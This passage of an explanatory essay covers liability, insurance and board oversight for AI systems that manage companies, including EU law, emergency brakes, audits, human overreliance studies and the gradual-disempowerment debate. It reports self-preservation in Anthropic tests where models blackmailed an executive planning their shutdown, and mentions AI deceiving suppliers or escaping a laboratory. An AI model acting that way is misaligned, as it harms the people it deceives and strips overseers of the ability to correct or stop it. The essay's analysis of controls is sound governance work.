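European law may give her a better claim against the developer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's introduction says that AI developers should be treated as manufacturers. A manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a product that was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the claimant doesn't have to prove negligence. A company that builds an AI for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the plant's owner could be liable under the same rules if it had built the AI itself.

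The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", while the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither directive would have covered a product launched that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this.

Proving that an AI is defective would normally require access to its developer's records. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge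 of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. If the defect came from an update under the developer's control, the developer can't avoid liability by saying that the original version was safe.

The developer's best argument might be that its AI worked as intended and the company gave it a bad goal, such as maximising cash at the end of year three. But courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, and a profit target is one of the most foreseeable instructions a company could give an AI manager.

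The directive would cover the son's injury and probably the damage to the house. It would not cover the €300,000 of crops, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover people who only lose money, such as a supplier an AI deceived. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out this limit and reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. Most bad executive decisions make people lose money or jobs without injuring anyone, so the directive leaves out much of the harm an AI manager is likely to do.

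A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those losses, but the European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Claimants would still have had to prove that someone was at fault under national law, but courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but those fines don't compensate the farmer.

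Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants liability to cover the testing and development of AI as well. The Product Liability Directive exempts manufacturers that never put their product on the market or into service, so it might not cover an AI that escapes from a laboratory and does damage. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses this gap with Brando Benifei, a Socialist MEP, along with how to divide responsibility among the many firms that may contribute to one AI system.

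### The insurers

A company's general liability insurance would normally pay for an accident like the leak, though many policies exclude pollution. In Britain, the farmer can claim directly from the insurer if the company is insolvent, but she gets no more than the policy covers. Policies may cover less as companies use more AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

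Directors' and officers' insurance pays for claims against the people who run a company. It typically covers human office holders, including a director accused of relying carelessly on an AI, but it would not cover an AI with a board seat. These policies usually exclude injury, property damage and proven fraud, so the farmer could expect little from one even if she won against a director.

Insurers have begun to restrict directors' liability cover for decisions involving AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI, intended for directors' policies among others. If directors with that clause were sued for buying a rival after reading an AI's valuation, they might have to pay for their own defence, even if a bank had also advised them. Policies differ, so a board should check for such a clause before it delegates anything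 to an AI.

### Whether anyone is to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. We normally blame people only if they could foresee what would happen and had some control over it. Such a machine acts on rules its makers didn't write and its users can't inspect, so neither group may meet these conditions. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that it can't always find a responsible person.

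Delegating decisions to an AI leaves a smaller gap in responsibility than it first seems. If a board lets an AI control tank maintenance without an outside inspection and a tank fails, the board can be held responsible, because it chose to delegate and could have foreseen trouble. The gap remains if the board tested the system, hired an inspector and watched the results, and a tank failed anyway. But accidents that were no one's fault also happened before AI, and the right of a farmer harmed by the failure to compensation need not depend on finding someone to blame.

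*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for harm they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention when a car drives itself. A finance clerk who has to approve 400 of an AI's payments in an eight-hour day could be in a similar position. She has 72 seconds to check each payment, and she will be on record as having approved any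 that turn out to be fraudulent.

One reply to Matthias is that companies have long answered for acts that no single person chose. Philip Pettit defended holding groups responsible in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), partly because a group's decision can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose three directors will postpone a repair only if the tank is safe for another year and the delay is legal. Anna believes both, Ben believes only that the tank is safe, and Carla believes only that the delay is legal. If they vote on each question separately, both pass two to one and the company postpones the repair, although Ben and Carla would each have voted against postponing. Nobody would excuse the company on the grounds that most of its directors disagreed with the result.

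This is a good answer to who should pay, whether or not an AI made the decision. It is also a fair basis for blaming a company whose people can change how it makes decisions. It is much less satisfying if the company consists of an AI and a bank account, because nobody there can feel ashamed or reform the company, and the account may be nearly empty.

### When the company cannot pay

Limited liability can make a plan profitable for shareholders even though it does more harm than good. Suppose a company worth €50 million considers a plan with a 90% chance of earning €20 million and a 10% chance of causing €500 million of harm. If things go wrong, the shareholders lose their €50 million and the victims bear the other €450 million. The expected results are:

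shareholders: 0.9 × €20 million − 0.1 × €50 million = €13 million

society: 0.9 × €20 million − 0.1 × €500 million = −€32 million

An AI told to maximise shareholder value would accept the plan. A human manager might too, but she might also refuse because she doesn't want to hurt anyone or go to prison.

Compulsory insurance for the other €450 million would cost €45 million (10%) if the insurer priced it fairly. The shareholders' expected gain of €13 million would become a loss of €32 million, the same as society's, and the AI would reject the plan. But the shareholders would have to pay the premium with new money. If the company paid it from its own €50 million, only €5 million would be left for its share of the damage, and the victims would be €45 million short.

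The premium must also reflect the risk of this particular plan. If the insurer thought the chance of disaster was 2%, it would charge €9 million, and the plan would still earn the shareholders €4 million on average. The plan stays profitable for them whenever the insurer's estimate is below about 2.9%. A flat yearly premium would not reflect that risk either, because the AI could adopt the plan the day after the company paid. The insurer would need a right to inspect the AI's plans and to refuse cover for the worst ones. It would also need data on how often AI managers cause disasters, and little such data exists.

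A minimum capital requirement works without such estimates. With €180 million at stake, the shareholders' expected gain and expected loss would both be €18 million, so any higher requirement would deter them. Paying all the victims would take €500 million. But capital rules also stop good plans. If the chance of disaster were only 1%, the plan would be worth €14.8 million to society. Fair insurance would cost €4.5 million, and the company would go ahead. Raising another €450 million might cost €22.5 million a year, at 5%, and a company that needed the money for a year would drop the plan. Combining a modest capital requirement with insurance therefore looks better than using either alone, since the shareholders still have something to lose.

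Naming a responsible person gives someone a reason to ask about the risk before the AI acts, even though it can't produce €450 million. British banks already have such a system. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise a supplier before a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. The same approach would suit AI managers if the named person had the power to stop the AI and the time and information to know when to stop it. Without these, the law would create the crumple zone that Elish described. A company should have to name a senior executive rather than the clerk with 400 payments.

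None of these remedies helps if nobody knows whose AI it was. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, published in February 2026, proposes rules for assigning owners to such systems. Its example is an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions and paying its bills after the record of its owner has disappeared. If an AI can be traced to its creator, the creator would own it, much as the owner of a cow owns the calf. This would also apply to an AI created by another AI. If an AI runs in the cloud and nobody can trace it, the first person to get decrypted access and take custody would own it. If an AI was too troublesome for anyone to want, the government or charities could pay a bounty.

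The proposal mainly addresses untaxed and unsupervised AI. It would help stop a system that is still doing harm, but it is less promising as a way to compensate people already harmed. If new owners inherited an AI's debts, nobody would claim one that owed €500 million, and if they didn't, the victims would get nothing from them. Rewarding whoever breaks in first could also encourage attacks on systems whose owners are merely hard to find. Most companies that use an AI manager will be easy to identify, so the company's ability to pay will matter more to victims than a new ownership rule.

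The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who can't find anyone able to pay. Similarly, Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers, and a levy on motor insurers funds the payments.

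## How people keep authority over an AI that manages

A board can limit an AI manager with most of the tools it uses on a human one. It can reserve decisions for itself, cap spending, require its approval for certain actions, order audits and replace the manager. Pay and punishment are less likely to work on an AI. The other tools work only if people use them, and experiments suggest that people often stop questioning an AI that sounds confident.

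### Why pay and prison may not move an AI

The risk of losing a bonus, her next job or her freedom can deter a chief executive from hiding a loss, but an AI can't spend a bonus or go to prison. The board can replace an AI that manages badly, though doing so may not make the next one behave any better. The threat of replacement could also backfire, since several models in Anthropic's tests blackmailed the executive who planned to shut them down.

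Concern for the developer's reputation may still deter cheating. If one model manages thousands of companies and cheats at one of them, its developer could lose all the others as customers. That only happens if the others hear about the cheating, and companies like to keep such failures quiet. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), calls for companies to tell the people affected promptly and to share with the rest of the industry what went wrong.

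Without deterrence, a board has to rely more on choosing the AI carefully and limiting its authority at first. It can test an AI on 500 past decisions before appointing it, which is more than any human candidate would agree to, then put it in charge of one warehouse before giving it ten. The board can also deter carelessness in the people around the AI. For example, it could hold back part of the supervising executive's bonus for five years and cancel that part if a problem she should have caught comes to light.

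### Limits on what the AI may decide

A board's list of reserved decisions should describe effects as well as acts, because an AI that is not allowed to close a factory can still leave it with too few orders to stay open. A rule that reserves "any set of decisions that removes 50 jobs from a site within a year" would cover this. Someone other than the AI has to count the jobs, or the AI will in practice decide when the rule applies.

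Spending limits have a similar weakness. An AI limited to €50,000 an order can still spend €104 million a year if it places 40 orders of that size a week. The board therefore also needs a cap on total spending, which should cover commitments as well as payments. The monthly payments on a ten-year lease at €4,000 a month are far below the €50,000 cap, but the lease commits the company to €480,000.

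Nadella argues that the controls on what a model can do must sit outside the model. A company's bank, for example, can refuse payments above the AI's spending limit, however the AI has interpreted its instructions. But the bank can't stop the AI from signing a contract that exceeds the limit, and a court may hold the company to that contract if the supplier had no reason to know about the limit. So a person should tell large suppliers what the limit is.

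Approval matters most for acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing customer data. The person who approves needs time, information and a real chance to refuse. An AI that has negotiated a sale for three months might bring it to the board on the day the offer expires, when refusing means losing the buyer. Directors can avoid this by setting the terms before negotiations start and by treating no answer as a refusal.

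Approval also fails as a check if the approver says yes to nearly everything, as the supervising agent did in Project Vend. Fewer requests would help, so a board that wants dismissals reviewed carefully should probably not require approval for small purchases such as stationery.

### Records, audits and complaints

Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence", so that a company can work out how a result came about without asking the model. This evidence is better than the AI's own record of its actions only if somebody reads it.

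The number of decisions an auditor checks strongly affects whether she finds a problem. If an AI makes 10,000 purchases a year and 100 of them are bad, an auditor who checks 50 at random has about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. If she checks 300, the chance falls to about 5%. The auditor should pick the sample herself and also check every very large purchase, since a single bad one could do more damage than the other 99 combined.

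She should also be wary of using AI to check AI. Nadella accepts that models can test each other, but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model checking another. He thinks models must show their reasoning in a form people can read, but that this isn't enough, because nobody yet knows how to make that reasoning reliably reflect how the model reached its answer.

Employees and suppliers will notice some problems long before an auditor does, as the baristas in Stockholm did with the eggs. They need a way to report these problems that bypasses the AI. If the AI reads the company's email and sets the rota, a worker may expect to lose shifts for complaining, whether or not the AI would do that. A phone number for a named director is cheap to set up, but people will stop calling if nobody acts on their reports.

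The AI also needs someone who will answer its questions promptly. If an agent is unsure whether a discount is legal and gets no answer for three days, it has to guess or lose the customer.

### Stopping or replacing it

Nadella's best-known proposal is an emergency brake that would always let an authorised person pause a model or shut it down mid-task. He would treat advanced models like any powerful insider, who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

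A company needs someone who can stop the AI at once, without calling a board meeting, and it needs to be able to keep operating afterwards. For example, a director might stop an AI on a Friday morning because it seems to be paying a fake supplier. If the AI also runs the payroll, wages are due on Monday, and nobody else knows how to pay them, she will probably switch it back on. Next time, she may not switch it off at all. Andon Market had a small version of this problem when it couldn't sell two mugs because Luna was offline.

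The company could practise running without the AI for a day every few months. It would have to keep people who can do the AI's work, and six of them might cost €600,000 a year. That money looks wasted in any year when nothing goes wrong, and an AI told to cut costs would quickly identify it as a possible saving.

Stopping an AI halfway through a task can do damage too, for example if it has paid for a cargo but not yet booked the ship. Whoever takes over needs an up-to-date list of what the company has promised. Replacing the AI permanently is harder still if the supplier holds all its notes, so the contract should give the company a copy that people and other systems can read. If the new AI runs on the same underlying model, it may differ little from the old one.

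### Whether people notice when the AI is wrong

All these powers depend on somebody noticing a bad decision. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested nearly 300 managers and executives. Each saw a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own, and everybody forecast again.

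*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their stock forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who discussed their forecasts with each other lowered them by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts turned out to be worse than their first, while the discussion groups' second forecasts were better. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

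The accuracy result is weaker than it looks. Everyone forecast the same share price, Nvidia's, so their errors would tend to go the same way, and if the price had soared, the optimists would have been more accurate. The version of ChatGPT used in the study had no live market data. Decimals are also a doubtful measure of confidence, because someone who copies a number from a chatbot copies its decimals too. For boards, the largest omission is that no group consulted ChatGPT and then debated its answer, as directors normally would.

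Independent evidence does support part of the explanation, though. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models expect recent share-price trends to continue, although individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their range of likely outcomes was too narrow. If an executive expects a rising share price to keep rising and asks a chatbot for a second opinion, it may make the same mistake.

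Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school studied the problem on a larger scale, in three experiments with more than 1,300 people. In the experiments, described in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), people solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. A puzzle of this kind asks what a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents. Some people could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

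PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people answered about 46% of questions correctly without a chatbot. With one, they answered 71% correctly when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

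These figures don't show that people should avoid AI advice. If *p* is the share of answers the chatbot gets right, its users do better on average than people working alone when:

71*p* + 31(1 − *p*) > 46

That is true whenever the chatbot is right more than about 38% of the time. For thousands of small decisions, deferring to a good AI may be sensible. But a board makes a few large decisions, and one wrong acquisition can cost more than the company gains from years of slightly better decisions on average.

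Shaw and Nave found that people questioned wrong answers much more when they were paid for accuracy and learned at once whether each answer was right. Payment alone may do less. In another 2026 study, reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers chose a model that was usually wrong on the questions. With AI, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and the share of people who admitted they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. Paying people for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16%. Directors have a lot of money at stake but may wait five years to learn whether a decision was right, so they lack the feedback that probably helped most.

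Experience may protect managers from overconfidence when they use AI better than education does. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI help with business strategy among 976 managers. Highly educated managers became more overconfident and complacent, especially with AI agents that reasoned the way they did. More experienced managers produced better strategies without becoming overconfident. Comparisons between subgroups are weaker evidence than a trial's main result, but this one is a reason not to leave the checking of an AI to highly educated people with little experience.

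That raises the question of where experienced managers will come from. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* gives the example of a loan officer who gets used to following correct recommendations and then struggles with an unusual application that the system doesn't flag. On 2 November 2026, researchers at the University of Stavanger finished a trial testing whether AI advice affects people's later judgment in management cases. Its registration, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026), gives the design but no results yet.

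### How advice becomes authority

An AI adviser can end up in charge without anyone voting for it, partly because it works faster than the people it advises. If it recommends a price every ten minutes and the sales manager answers twice a day, somebody will suggest letting it set prices while she is in meetings. The number of recommendations also matters, because a manager who receives 200 a day can read only a few of them properly.

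Directors can also find it hard to disagree with an AI. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall that one advantage of AI is that it can flag when a director seems to be deciding against the facts. This is useful when the director is wrong, but a director who is right for reasons that aren't in the board papers has to argue against a system that everyone else thinks is neutral.

A manager who can block an AI's decisions may have a record that counts against her even if she does her job well. For example, an AI might propose 1,000 purchases a year, of which 20 are bad. If the manager blocks half of the bad ones and mistakenly blocks 3% of the good ones, she has objected 39 times and been wrong 29 times. But if a bad purchase costs €200,000 and a wrongly blocked one costs €10,000, she has saved the company €2 million at a cost of €290,000. A company that judges her by how often she was right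 will tell her to stop objecting, even though her objections saved it €1.71 million overall.

Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh fund with SKAI on its board, has set targets that could make objecting harder. Its chief executive at the time, Nurlan Zhakupov, told a government session that within two years people would make 70% of management decisions "with the participation of artificial intelligence", according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*. For 2026, every company in the group also had to use AI to raise its EBITDA by 5%. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and some accounting costs.

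"Participation" could mean that an AI summarised a paper or that it chose the contractor. At KazMunayGas, the national oil company, one system recommends how to maintain the pressure in oil reservoirs, a technical question on which AI may well do better than people. But the 70% target gives every decision equal weight, so an order for office chairs counts as much as a pipeline. Managers can meet the target by adding an AI summary to every decision, which would change little.

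The profit target gives managers a stronger incentive to accept the AI's proposals. In a company with EBITDA of $1 billion, they have to credit $50 million of gains to AI. A manager who rejects an AI's $2 million proposal has to find that gain elsewhere, even if the proposal is bad. The fund could balance this by also publishing how often managers rejected the AI's advice and how those decisions turned out.

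Zhakupov has since lost his post, but the plan may continue without him. President Tokayev has ordered an assessment of the fund's work by 31 March 2027 and wants more emphasis on digital technology and AI, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*.

Even without a target, competition can push companies to reduce human oversight. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to rivals that let AI decide. The pressure is probably stronger for decisions that need to be made quickly. A shop that takes two hours to approve each price change may lose sales, while a board that spends another week on a factory closure loses little.

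*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to describe two ways AI could replace people in firms. In one, firms gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. In the other, firms are already either all human or all machine, and the human ones disappear suddenly once machine production becomes cheap enough. A government that watched for companies slowly handing over control would get no warning of the second. In one case of the model, human coordinators' wages rise at first because firms grow larger, then fall, so high pay for managers today is weak evidence that companies will still need them in ten years.

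### Whether many small delegations add up

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people could lose control of the economy even if no AI tries to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%. A company that needs its staff has to keep them reasonably content, and a government that depends on their taxes has to listen to them.

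If AI does the work, staff can no longer strike effectively, and households earn less, which gives them less influence over what companies make. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what voters want. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence the rules, which makes further delegation easier. This can all happen even if each board makes a sensible decision for its own company.

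The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts the economic part of the argument. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies, and AI could invest on their behalf. He thinks that if the AI does what its owners want, a few people would become very powerful, which is bad but different from everybody losing power. He adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

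His point about owners is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for an employee with no shares. The point about time depends on whether people can still take decisions back from AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop training people for work that AI will soon do. A company can replace its AI buyer by hiring a human buyer from a competitor, but it will find nobody to hire if no company has trained a buyer for 15 years.

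*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers people permanently disempowered only if they have lost every realistic way to restore their influence. Depending on AI, or delegating to it for a while, isn't enough. People could be permanently disempowered and still keep formal authority. For example, Britain's tax office belongs to the king in name, but he has no say in tax rates.

British kings didn't lose that power peacefully, however; Parliament fought a civil war over it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who organise and resist. Unions, voters and angry shareholders could slow or reverse delegation long before it became permanent. Such resistance makes a smooth loss of human control less likely, but it could still fail.

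The change could also begin before any AI runs a company. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their output drifts from what people value, important work will drift too. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal form for AI-run companies with human owners, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that AI will become a large part of the economy anyway and that some of the remedies are political. That response is fair but incomplete. No single board can fix the tax system, but boards do decide whether their own company could still run without its AI.

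### How far executives want to go

Public positions differ partly because they concern different powers. Nadella cares about who can stop the AI, and wants to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Pippa Begg of Board Intelligence opposes giving AI a formal vote. Mark Freebairn of Odgers told Birchall that giving a bot a seat and a vote means accepting that it adds as much value as a human. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that it would be to his shame if OpenAI weren't the first big company run by an AI chief executive.

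Nadella and Altman, like Begg, have something to sell. Microsoft sells AI and tools for controlling it, and OpenAI sells the models that might replace executives.

Begg's line on AI voting is the easiest to enforce, because a board either counts an AI's vote or doesn't. It may not be the most important, since eight human directors can outvote one AI but may never see most of what an AI chief executive does with the company's bank account. Altman's forecast and Nadella's brake are compatible in principle, because a human board could appoint an AI chief executive and keep the power to stop it. To be able to use that power, the board would have to keep paying people who could take over immediately, and their salaries would use up part of the savings that made the AI attractive.
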